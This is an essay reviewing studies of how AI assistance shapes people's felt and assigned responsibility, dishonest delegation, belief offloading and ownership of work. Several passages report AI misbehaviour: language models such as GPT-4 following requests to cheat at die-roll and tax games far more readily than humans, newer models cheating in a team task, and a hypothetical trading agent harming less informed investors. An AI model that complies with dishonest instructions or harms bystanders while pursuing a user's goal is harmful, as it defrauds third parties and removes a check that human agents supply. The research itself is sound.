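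One can still compare the sizes of the two effects. Dividing the test statistic by one less than the number of participants gives a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1:

- Participants' own responsibility: 98.87 / 273 ≈ 0.36
- The AI's responsibility: 11.35 / 273 ≈ 0.04

Participants felt slightly less responsible, although the abstract wrongly reports no change. They did not simply attribute the lost responsibility to the AI.

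Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have some meaningful choice, but the study's design allows another explanation. Participants with several actions chose wrongly more often in the first nine rounds, so they had probably caused avoidable crashes. They may have been thinking of those crashes when they answered questions about "the crash". Participants with one action had little chance to crash before the tenth round, when nothing they could do would have saved the drone. They may have rated their responsibility lower just because they understood that they couldn't have prevented that crash.

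Participants also had to answer three questions about their reasoning after each decision. This may have kept them thinking about their choices in a way that working in an office where no one asks for reasons would not.

Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment that found a gradual effect rather than a threshold. People's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives, weaker with a medium number and weakest with one. The two results can both be right, because this experiment measured sense of agency rather than responsibility. A person might feel somewhat less in control with two options than with six, but just as responsible for choosing the wrong one.

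Participants held the AI responsible for the crash, and Faas and colleagues also infer from this that participants treated it as a moral agent. That inference goes too far, because participants rated the statement that the system "was responsible for the crash of the drone", and one can say the same about a broken propeller, meaning only that it caused the crash.

In a higher-stakes experiment by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they interacted with either of two AIs, and the AIs' behaviour influenced their decisions.

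The indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult situations. This result is compatible with the ratings because it concerns the effect of facing a hard choice, while the ratings result concerns the effect of working with an AI. A cadet might feel strongly that he is the one acting when civilians are nearby, and still say that he is less responsible because an AI took part.

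### What observers assign to a reviewer and an AI

The claimant's view of the officer's responsibility is separate from the officer's own view. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) tested how outsiders judge such cases. Each of 300 adults read a short story about a legal decision that a human reviewer had made with an AI's help. The decision was wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information.

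The story had three versions. With low AI involvement, the AI searched for documents and organised information, and the reviewer assessed the evidence independently. With moderate involvement, the AI made a recommendation and gave reasons, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and change or reject the recommendation. With high involvement, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

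Participants rated the reviewer and the AI on seven-point scales. The ownership questions asked whether the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own, and the control questions asked how far the reviewer could influence or correct it. These were the average ratings:

| Rating | Low AI | Moderate AI | High AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's ownership of the decision | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |
| Reviewer's control over the decision | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
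| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

All four ratings come from people judging a fictional case, so they measure how much responsibility those people assign, not whether a real reviewer would regard the decision as his own.

Liu and Li warn against treating the ownership and control ratings as the reason the reviewer's responsibility fell. Participants read in the stories how much authority the reviewer had, so those who read that the reviewer only looked for procedural errors will naturally say he had little control. The stories also change the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and his chances to intervene together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

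A fourth story could have separated the effect of the AI's contribution from that of the reviewer's loss of authority. In it, the AI would do most of the analysis, but the reviewer would have time to read everything and full power to overrule the AI. If participants blamed this reviewer as much as the one in the first story, the fall in blame would come from the loss of authority, not from the AI's contribution alone.

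From the first story to the third, the reviewer's rating fell by 1.69 points while the AI's rose by 2.77, which suggests that people do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility between the two. The responsibility scale also mixes several things, including blame, accountability and the duty to prevent errors. An observer might think the reviewer in the third story deserved less blame but still had to explain the decision, and the average would not show this.

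### More responsibility for people paired with an AI

In the experiments described so far, the human's responsibility mostly fell as the machine did more. But in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 participants in total and found that people assign more responsibility to someone who works with an AI than to someone who works with a human colleague.

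Participants read about a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members, which Nyilasy and colleagues converted into a score from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more responsibility for the person.

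In some versions participants imagined themselves as that person. In others they judged an employee, who in the fourth study was called Jo.

| Study | Participants | Whose share | With an AI | With a colleague | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | One's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in all | An employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
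| 3 | 296 | One's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4, first person | 601 in all | One's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4, third person | | Jo's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect appeared in every study, although it was small in the first. It was about as strong for a filing error that made another team work overtime as for falsified financial records.

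Participants in the fourth study took more responsibility when their imagined teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues had reasons to expect the opposite, since people often distrust algorithms and blame them for errors, and tend to protect themselves from blame. Participants did go easier on themselves than on Jo, by roughly nine points.

Nyilasy and colleagues propose perceived autonomy as the explanation. People think an AI works within limits others have set, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled the result. In the second study, participants also used sliders to compare the two members' autonomy. The person scored about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a colleague. In a statistical model, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point rise in the person's share of responsibility.

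Nyilasy and colleagues also tested two rival explanations. The first was that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and prompts them to take charge of the mistake, but participants in the third study reported feeling no more threatened by an AI than by a colleague. The second was that people excuse the AI because they think it has less of a mind. Participants in the fourth study did think this, but their ratings of the AI's mind did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

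The evidence that perceived autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, on a similar slider, so they may have adjusted the second answer to fit the first. A stronger test would be to describe the AI as more or less free to decide and check whether the division changes. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, though they have published their data.

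The averages also hide a good deal of disagreement. When both members of the team were human, most participants in the second study put the slider near the middle, and the standard deviation for serious harm was 10.8. When one member was an AI, it was 22.7. Some participants apparently put nearly all the blame on the person while others still blamed the machine, and a claimant who rings the benefits office might do either.

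Nyilasy and colleagues warn that employees who work with AI may take an unfair amount of blame, which would make them what Elish calls moral crumple zones. But the employee's share of about 65 points out of 100 is unfair only if the AI could deserve the other 35. If no machine can be responsible, the more serious problem is that the slider left out the bank's managers and the AI's developer.

### Why the results seem to conflict

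Sorting the results by what they measure does not remove the conflict.

| Experiment | Measure | What varied | The person's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft simulator | Sense of agency | How much the automation did | Lower with more automation |
| Delivery drone | Felt responsibility | How many actions a participant could select | Lower with only one |
| Military cadets | Felt responsibility | Interaction with an AI | Lower with either AI |
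| Bank team, first person | Felt responsibility, imagined | An AI or a human teammate | Higher with an AI |
| Bank team, third person | Assigned responsibility | An AI or a human teammate | Higher with an AI |
| Legal decision | Assigned responsibility | The AI's role and the reviewer's authority | Lower when the AI did more |

Both felt and assigned responsibility rose in the bank studies. Felt responsibility fell in the drone and cadet experiments, and assigned responsibility fell in the legal case.

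The studies' different comparisons explain most of this. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, and no participant in their studies imagined working alone. Their results are compatible with the idea that any partner lowers a person's sense of responsibility, but an AI lowers it less than a colleague does. If so, the officer would feel less responsible for the refusal than if he had read the claim and written the letter himself, but more responsible than if a colleague had drafted the letter for him. None of these experiments compared all three arrangements: working alone, with an AI and with a colleague.

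The studies also differed in who had authority. The loan stories described a team of two and put neither member in charge. In the third legal story, the reviewer did little but confirm, and in the drone experiment one group had a single action to accept or reject. Nyilasy and colleagues expect that their effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or the person had to follow a fixed procedure. The third legal story fits this, since it was the only one in which participants held the AI more responsible than the human.

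The conflict over felt responsibility is harder to settle because participants in the bank studies only predicted how responsible they would be for a mistake in a job they had never held. People may judge themselves more strictly for an imagined mistake than for one real mistake in a day of processing files. The drone experiment recorded how people felt after making real choices, although they knew that no drone had crashed.

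Outside the laboratory, people often choose whether to involve an AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who attributed more responsibility to an AI were more likely to involve it in deciding how much money to give someone else. A survey that found weak feelings of responsibility among heavy AI users would therefore not show that using AI caused those feelings.

Testing the claim about accountability also requires an experiment that varies only how clear it is who will have to answer for the result, and none of these experiments did that. Researchers could give two groups the same drone and the same choices, but tell only one group that they would have to explain any crash to the drone's owner.

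## How handing a task to AI changes what people are willing to do

A person can feel less responsible for a decision and still behave as before. To find out whether AI changes how people behave, researchers have to tempt them and see what they do. The officer in the benefits office had little to gain from refusing the claim, but suppose his manager earns a bonus for cutting the department's spending. She would never tell an officer to refuse a valid claim, but the AI system has a setting that runs from "accuracy" to "savings", and she could move it towards savings.

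### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves if they didn't. He used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people escape this self-condemnation without giving up their standards.

Two of his eight mechanisms make a person feel less responsible. One is displacement, in which he attributes his actions to an authority, as someone ordered to give electric shocks might. The other is diffusion, in which he sees responsibility as shared with others, as Darley and Latané's bystanders did. The manager could tell herself that the system chooses which claims to refuse, or that the supplier, her director and the officers are involved too.

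Bandura's theory implies that people will do things through a machine that they would not do themselves, especially if they can easily place the responsibility elsewhere. But delegating to AI is an awkward fit for what Bandura calls displacement of responsibility. In his standard case, people shift responsibility up to whoever gave the order, whereas a manager who delegates to AI would be shifting it down to a system that takes orders from her.

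### The die-roll experiments

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each reported one, two cents for each two, and so on up to six cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

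In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each result | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the program should report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
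| Goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get dishonest reports without spelling out the dishonesty. They could do this by turning a dial towards profit, but to cheat by writing a rule, they had to state that a two should be reported as a six.

But honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who wrote explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Vagueness can't explain this, because these participants had to specify every lie. Perhaps writing a false rule once, before any die is rolled, is easier than seeing a two and typing a six.

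The 15 per cent figure may make people look more dishonest than they were. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they chose the notch at the accuracy end, so someone who picked one of the seven notches at random had about a 14 per cent chance of counting as honest. But not all participants chose at random. If they had, about one in six of those who cheated would have chosen the notch for full cheating, whereas between a third and a half did, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported numbers instead.

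In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they cheated at almost the same rates as people who had no choice. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when they could give vague instructions, but the proportion was about the same for all three methods. If people were looking for moral cover, they should have chosen the machine more often when it offered more cover. It seems more likely that many took advantage of the cover only once they had it.

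### Asking a person or a machine to cheat

These two studies compared using a machine with doing the task oneself. They don't show that people behave worse with a machine than with a human assistant, who could also take some of the blame.

Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, based on what participants later said they had intended. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

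In another study, 695 participants played a tax game. They earned money by sorting numbers and then had to report their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they intended a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and a machine to declare 82.9 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small, and independent readers of the participants' instructions didn't detect it.

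Each participant wrote both instructions, so some may have kept them similar to appear consistent. Even so, these results suggest that how people give instructions affects their honesty more than whether the agent is a machine.

People can easily hint at cheating when they write instructions in ordinary language. Scientific American quotes one participant who wrote that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", and another who wrote bluntly, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Yet people who wrote instructions asked for cheating about as often as those who set explicit rules, and far less often than those who used the dial, so being able to hint was apparently not enough to produce the dial's results. The dial also supplied a respectable phrase, "maximize profit", which meant people didn't have to put what they wanted into their own words.

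Humans and machines differed most in how they responded to these instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and paid them extra for reporting what the writer of the instructions expected. When the writer wanted full cheating, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent of responses from the language model GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The difference remained when people received instructions meant for machines and machines received instructions meant for people.

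A human assistant therefore provides a check that these machines mostly did not. The manager alone decides how to set the dial, but if she had to ask her officers to refuse valid claims, some would say no, and she would have to defend the request.

The compliance rates come from models released in 2024 or earlier and may not apply to current ones. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven newer models as agents in a team task. When a fellow agent stayed silent, cheating ranged from 0 per cent for two Claude models to 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The experiment did not test whether the models would obey a person who asked them to cheat, but it suggests that current models vary too much for a single figure to describe them all.

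### Why people cheated more

Zoe Rahwan, who worked on the die-roll studies, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?* that sending a drone into a shop to take something feels different from shoplifting in person, because the machine acts as a buffer. She adds that a vague goal gives people plausible deniability.

The experiments by Köbis and colleagues show that people behaved differently when they handed a task to AI, but the researchers inferred that people felt less responsible. At the end of the first study, they asked participants how responsible and how guilty they felt, and how much they feared punishment. They report that they could not clearly interpret the answers. Even a clear pattern might have reflected how participants justified their conduct, because they answered after making their choices.

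People cheated about as much when they could see what the dial would do, so the cheating did not depend on ignorance of how the machine worked. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* with 788 people, all of whom used a dial. Some could preview the reports that each setting would produce, and they tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 among people without a preview. On a scale from 1 for accurate reports to 7 for the most inflated, people with the preview chose 4.28 on average and those without chose 4.09.

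Engelmann and colleagues also changed the words on the dial for half of the participants, from "accuracy" and "profit" to "honesty" and "cheating". The average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56. With the profit label, the most common choice was maximum inflation, at 31 per cent. With the cheating label, the most common choice was complete honesty, at 30 per cent, though 20 per cent still chose the maximum.

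This fits moral disengagement, since another of Bandura's mechanisms is describing bad conduct in harmless words. But it also fits a more innocent explanation. Participants in paid studies might reasonably think that a dial marked "maximize profit" is part of the game, and that the researchers don't mind how they set it. They would then learn from the word "cheating" that a rule applies, rather than be reminded of one they were ignoring. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking people beforehand whether a high setting is allowed.

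The risk of getting caught may also matter. All participants in the die-roll studies saw the rolls on a computer, so they could suspect that the researchers had a record. Köbis and colleagues note that this version of the task tends to make people more honest. A dial setting is easier to defend than a false report typed directly under the recorded roll. If that difference influenced people, they were trying to avoid punishment rather than guilt.

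Embarrassment about asking another person to cheat seems a less likely explanation. If it were important, people would have asked the chatbot to cheat much more than they asked human agents to, and they didn't. But the human agents were anonymous strangers on the internet, and the manager might find it much harder to make the same request of an officer she sees every day.

Other studies come closer to measuring the link with responsibility. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to use it, even though involving ChatGPT made the experiment longer. This suggests that shifting responsibility is one motive, but the correlation can't show that the belief caused the choice. Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a real donation decision modelled on the trolley problem, a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person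 to save several. They found higher rates of delegation to AI whether the decision was framed positively or negatively. People may hand over such a decision to avoid blame, or because they think the AI will decide better.

After trying each method, 74 per cent of participants in both the die-roll and the tax studies said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future than hand them over.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

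Köbis and colleagues mention several real cases in which software was used to make money at other people's expense. A ride-sharing company's algorithm prompted drivers to move to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. Another company sold software to landlords with the promise of "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", and the software fixed prices unlawfully. Engelmann and colleagues give a similar example of an Airbnb host who would be unlikely to call a meeting of the neighbours to fix prices, but might use an algorithm that had the same effect.

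The cases show that the danger is real, but not how much of the misconduct came from delegation, because nobody compared these users with similar people who set their own prices. Some landlords would have charged as much as they could anyway. Records of what people told the software may not answer the question either. Rahwan points out that if a log contains the instruction "maximize my profit," a reader may not be able to tell whether the user meant it innocently.

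There is evidence that behavior in the die-roll task predicts conduct elsewhere, such as fare dodging on public transport, but it comes from people who reported their own rolls. It doesn't follow that someone who turns a dial to gain up to 25 cents from a research budget would also use one to deprive a disabled claimant of her income.

About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they had to report the rolls themselves, and random assignment makes it unlikely that those given the dial had worse characters. The dial changed how people used their moral capacities in one session. The experiments do not show that people had lost those capacities, and they did not test whether years of using such a dial would weaken them.

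### Proxy agency

In moral disengagement, a person is at least dimly aware of doing something wrong and finds a way to live with it. According to the proxy agency hypothesis, AI can cause a different failure. The AI's actions feel so much like the person's own that she never thinks to question them. The hypothesis comes from *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an unpublished, anonymous draft that proposes experiments but reports none.

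The draft's main example is an investor whose AI agent has learned from three years of her trades. Its decisions look like ones she would have made, so she approves every strategy. Under competitive pressure, the agent begins to exploit thinly traded securities in ways that harm less informed investors. She may see these trades, but she regards them as her own skilful investing.

Bandura had already used the term "proxy agency" for getting others to act on one's behalf, while still knowing that they are somebody else. The draft uses it for cases where the user stops experiencing that difference. The draft builds on the extended mind thesis, but its claim is about how the machine's actions feel to the user, and it does not free her of responsibility for them.

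The argument's premise is that people start to examine their own conduct when something seems wrong. Drivers, for example, don't assess the morality of every lane change. If an AI system almost always does what its user would have done, little seems wrong to her, and she may mistake a harmful action for another good decision. The draft acknowledges that she would still notice vivid or obvious harm.

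This describes the officer's lapse better than moral disengagement does, because he noticed nothing he needed to excuse. But his system had not learned from his own decisions, and hurry or trust could explain why he left the bank letter unread. People also stop checking systems that are merely reliable. The draft also acknowledges that some psychologists think moral disengagement can occur with little awareness. If so, failing to notice a harm would not distinguish the two.

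The die-roll studies can't decide between them, because the programs knew nothing about the people who used them. The explanations do make different predictions about someone who lets an AI system do harm:

| | Moral disengagement | Proxy agency |
|---|---|---|
| Whose action it seems to be | Largely the system's | The person's own |
| Awareness of the harm | Present, at least faintly | Weak or absent at first |
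| Effect of training the system on the person's own decisions | No particular increase in harm | The person lets more harm through |

Researchers could test these predictions in the benefits office by giving half the officers a system trained on their own past decisions and the other half one trained on everyone's. The two systems would have to be equally accurate, so that greater trust in the better one could not explain the result. After some months, both systems would begin to recommend the same wrongful refusals, on test files that affect no real claimant. The researchers would count how many of these refusals each officer approved, then ask him whether he had noticed a problem and whose decisions he thought the refusals were.

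If officers had noticed the problem but attributed the refusals to the system, that would support the moral disengagement explanation. The proxy agency hypothesis would gain support if officers with the personalised system approved more of the refusals, regarded them as their own decisions and had seen nothing wrong. The researchers could then show the officers similar refusals, presented as a colleague's work. Officers who quickly found the mistakes there had the knowledge to catch them in their own files, while those who missed them again may not have known the rule.

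## What happens to reasons and ownership when AI shapes the work

When the claimant finally reaches the officer, he may be polite, and even sorry for her, but still fail to give her a reason for the refusal. This can happen in three ways.

He may be unable to reconstruct his reasons for approving her letter. He approved it six weeks ago along with forty others, without forming a view about her savings. When he opens her record, he finds the system's recommendation and the time he clicked to approve it. Many people would invent a reason, but he can tell that he doesn't have one.

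The officer may repeat the system's reason without endorsing it. Suppose he reads the claimant the line in the draft that puts her savings above the limit, and she replies that the money was compensation. If he believed the line, he would now have to defend it or take it back, but he never had an opinion about it, so he reads it to her again.

Or he may be able to give reasons but think it isn't his place. He has known the exemptions by heart for years, and with her bank letter on the screen he could tell her in two minutes that the refusal was wrong. Instead he tells her that the system does the assessments now and that there is a form for appeals.

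An officer who can't reconstruct the reasons for his decision may still feel that he owes some to the person who asks, and go and look for them. Another officer may know everything he needs to answer her but no longer think the question is his to answer. A memory test would detect only the first officer's problem. Studies of what people remember about AI-assisted work are therefore weak evidence of whether they are willing to answer for it.

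### Delegating an inquiry and giving up a belief

The officer who repeats the draft's reason at least knows that it came from the system. People can also come to believe a system's conclusion without having any reasons of their own. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading. They developed the idea from cognitive offloading, in which people use their surroundings to save mental effort, for example by storing passwords on a computer. A belief differs from a password because it guides what a person does and concludes. In their view, believing something also means taking a stance that one must answer for.

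They set three conditions for saying that someone has offloaded a belief onto an AI system:

1. **Uptake:** the person adopts the belief at least partly because of how the system framed, combined or recommended it.
2. **Formation:** the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. **Integration:** the person's later thinking and conduct stay in line with what the system said.

The officer's belief that this claimant had too much in savings meets the first two conditions at most, since he acted on it once and forgot her. But suppose he spends a year approving drafts that count every large deposit as savings. Then the system goes down, and he decides a claim by hand and counts a large deposit as savings without looking further. His belief that large deposits are savings meets all three conditions. Guingrich and colleagues add that beliefs form networks, so a change in one can spread to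 others. For example, the officer might start to suspect that claimants who explain their deposits are lying.

Guingrich and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the third condition is necessary. They first present all three conditions as necessary, but later allow that the first two may be enough and that the third marks when the belief becomes stable. Requiring all three is more useful here because it distinguishes a brief lapse in care from a lasting change in how someone thinks.

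Guingrich and colleagues distinguish belief offloading from belief delegation. Someone who asks an AI system to collect the arguments for and against a policy, and then makes up her own mind, has delegated the inquiry. She has offloaded the belief if she accepts the policy mainly because the system endorsed it, or keeps accepting it only as long as the system does. In their view, delegation hands over the work of finding out, while offloading hands over ownership of the belief. To delegate, an officer could ask the system to list every deposit over a certain size, with the document that explains it, and then decide the claim himself.

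In one of their examples, delegating turns into offloading without the user noticing. A man asks a chatbot to help him word a complaint to his partner. The chatbot suggests some phrases and also tells him that his partner has been inconsiderate. He starts an argument on the assumption that his partner doesn't respect him, and this belief influences his later decisions about the relationship. Although he only asked for help with wording, he also took on a moral judgement about his partner. He may well feel that the judgement is his own, since the conditions concern where a belief came from and what it does, and a person can be mistaken about where it came from.

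The line between delegating and offloading is harder to draw than these examples suggest, because people hold many sensible beliefs mainly on someone else's word. A patient usually believes a drug is safe because her doctor endorsed it. Guingrich and colleagues reply that human testimony passes on a belief someone already holds, whereas an AI system generates or frames a claim the user would not have reached alone. But doctors also frame and combine what they have read, often in ways their patients never could. The important difference, if there is one, may be that doctors have to answer for what they tell their patients.

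Guingrich and colleagues present no data, and they leave open who is prone to belief offloading and what the minimum condition for owning a belief is.

### Whether a system's word can be a reason

In *The Testimony Gap*, the philosophers Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that the doctor's answerability is decisive. Sparrow had earlier argued that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He and Flenady now argue that if machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't be responsible for what they tell us either.

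The argument relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of claiming, in which a speaker who claims something commits herself to whatever follows from it and to defending it with reasons. Someone who claims that an object is made entirely of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. A two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire hasn't really claimed this, because she doesn't grasp that she should now pick up her favourite toy and run.

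Sparrow and Flenady's argument has four steps:

1. To assert something is to do something for which one can be held responsible.
2. Machines can't be held responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if some person vouches for it.

Most writers on AI ethics accept the second step. Sparrow and Flenady accept it for their own, more controversial reason. They think words like "remorse" and "punishment" make no sense when applied to something without an expressive face or body. But they point out that the rest of the argument works for anyone who accepts the step on other grounds.

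The fourth step seems too strong. A family that knows its smoke alarm is reliable has a good reason to leave the house when it goes off, even if nobody vouches for the alarm. Brandom allows that when a parrot squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red, a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady reply that a person who watches a machine, finds it reliable and forms beliefs accordingly has taken responsibility for doing so. That is fair, but it means that the machine's output can be good evidence, even though it doesn't come from someone who has made a claim and can be challenged on it.

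This narrower point is enough for the claimant's case. If the system usually reads bank statements correctly, its recommendation may have been decent evidence that she was over the limit. But when she objected that the money was compensation, she needed someone to defend or withdraw that conclusion, and an officer who only reads the draft aloud does neither.

If the officer tells the claimant "the system said so", he is only excusing himself for having believed it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that to justify the belief, he would have to give his reasons for relying on the system. He wouldn't need to explain how the software works. They think it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched the system over time and found it reliable. The officer could say that he had compared fifty of its readings with the bank letters and found no mistakes, and the claimant could then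 ask how many of those involved compensation.

Sparrow and Flenady think people rarely notice the testimony gap because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before they use it. Those who trust the machine are really trusting its designer, manufacturer or regulator. In an office, this trust may be unfounded. An officer may assume that the purchasing manager checked the system, while the manager assumes that the supplier tested it on cases like theirs and the supplier assumes that officers read the files.

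An organisation can also treat people as having vouched for claims they never meant to vouch for, or couldn't have, which Sparrow and Flenady regard as a form of injustice. For example, a department takes an officer's click to mean "I have checked this and I stand by it", when the officer, with forty files to clear before evening, may mean only that he has seen it.

Drafting the officer's explanation with AI could make matters worse. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's own use of AI, describes a 2023 study of email replies. AI drafts were more polished and more uniformly positive, but recipients who suspected AI involvement trusted the sender less. The claimant might react the same way to a polished letter of regret, and on Sparrow and Flenady's view she would have reason to, unless the officer was prepared to defend its contents.

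### Owning a decision and feeling answerable for it

In *Owning what one did not make*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish ownership from two experiences that are easily confused with it. They define experienced agency as the feeling of having shaped something through one's own decisions, and felt answerability as the sense of being obliged to explain it and stand behind it. Given this distinction, an officer who regards a refusal as the system's would not necessarily feel less obliged to explain it. The article is a conceptual analysis of creative work with AI and reports no new experiment.

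Hong and colleagues expect feelings of ownership, feelings of agency and actual responsibility to have different sources. People feel that something is theirs when they control it, know it closely and have put something of themselves into it. They feel agency when they can see their decisions taking effect. Their responsibility depends on neither feeling. A manager who approves an email that a secretary drafted can't disown it by saying he didn't write it, and Hong and colleagues conclude that someone can feel little ownership of a text and still be fully responsible for releasing it.

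People can also publicly claim authorship of work they don't feel is theirs. Hong and colleagues cite work by Draxler and colleagues on the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which users felt little ownership of text an AI had written for them but still declared themselves its authors.

Hong and colleagues introduce the term "authorship legitimation deficit" for a mismatch between the role a person claims and what that role requires. They imagine a writer in a personal essay workshop who directs an AI system, selects passages and revises them heavily. She feels in control of the changes, but the finished essay doesn't feel like hers. She can fairly claim credit as an editor, but the same contribution doesn't support a claim to be the author if the workshop agreed beforehand that an author must experience the essay as her own work.

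The idea applies to the benefits office with a small change. The letter presents the officer as the person who decided the claim, but deciding a claim presumably requires forming a judgement about it, and he only approved a draft. It would have been accurate to write "approved by" instead of "decided by". He would still have to answer for the approval.

Hong and colleagues also predict that, when knowledge, authority and duties are equal, people who feel more agency over the creative decisions in a piece of work will feel more answerable for it. They expect the link to be stronger for people who see the AI system as an intentional contributor, because they have someone else to credit or blame. Their evidence for this is indirect. In an experiment by Ciardo and colleagues, participants who attributed intentions to a robot felt less agency in a joint task, but the study did not measure whether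 anyone felt obliged to explain the result.

In the aircraft simulator, people's sense of agency fell as the machine did more. We can conclude that they would also have felt less obliged to answer for a collision only if we assume the link that Hong and colleagues propose. That link is still a hypothesis, and they say that finding no association, or one in the opposite direction, would count against it.

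### Essay writers and their own words

The best-known measurements of ownership in work with AI come from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions. One group of 18 used a chatbot, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. In a fourth session, 18 participants returned, and those who had used the chatbot wrote unaided and vice versa. The study lasted four months. Participants wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity, and researchers interviewed them after each session.

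In a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who wrote essays with a chatbot reported the least ownership of their work, and those who wrote without tools reported the most. People who used a search engine fell in between but still reported strong ownership. Chatbot users also had trouble quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier. Their brain recordings showed the weakest connections between regions, and these stayed weaker than expected when they later wrote without help. The researchers call this "cognitive debt".

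Quoting a sentence and explaining an argument are different abilities, so this may not be like the officer who can't reconstruct his reasons. Plenty of people could defend an essay they wrote last month without being able to recite a line of it. According to Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers also asked participants about their arguments. The study doesn't report the answers, which would have been the most relevant result for anyone interested in reasons.

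Stanković and colleagues have several other criticisms:

- **Sample size:** they calculate that detecting a medium-sized effect reliably would have taken about 159 participants.
- **The meaning of low ownership:** the interview questions asked about perceived authorship, so the answers may simply reflect how much of each essay the participant had really written.
- **The fourth session:** the results section reports that former chatbot users quoted more correctly than the people who had switched to the chatbot, and the discussion reports the reverse.
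- **Time pressure:** participants complained of too little time, which may have pushed them to rely on the chatbot more than they normally would.

The difference in quoting may well be real despite the small sample, because it showed up clearly with only 18 people in each group, though studies this small tend to exaggerate the size of an effect. The contradiction about the fourth session is a more serious problem, because the claim that the effects last depends on that session. If it is unclear which group remembered more, the session's memory results can't be used to show lasting harm.

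By the third session, chatbot users were mostly copying and pasting, according to Kosmyna and colleagues' summary of their results. A person who pastes in an essay and says it doesn't feel like hers is right. Her low sense of ownership shows that she noticed how little she had contributed, but it doesn't show that her capacity to own her work had shrunk. According to the same summary, essays that former chatbot users wrote unaided scored well with both human teachers and an AI judge.

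Kosmyna herself urges caution about the brain recordings. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, she explains that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can be a sign of deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or being overwhelmed.

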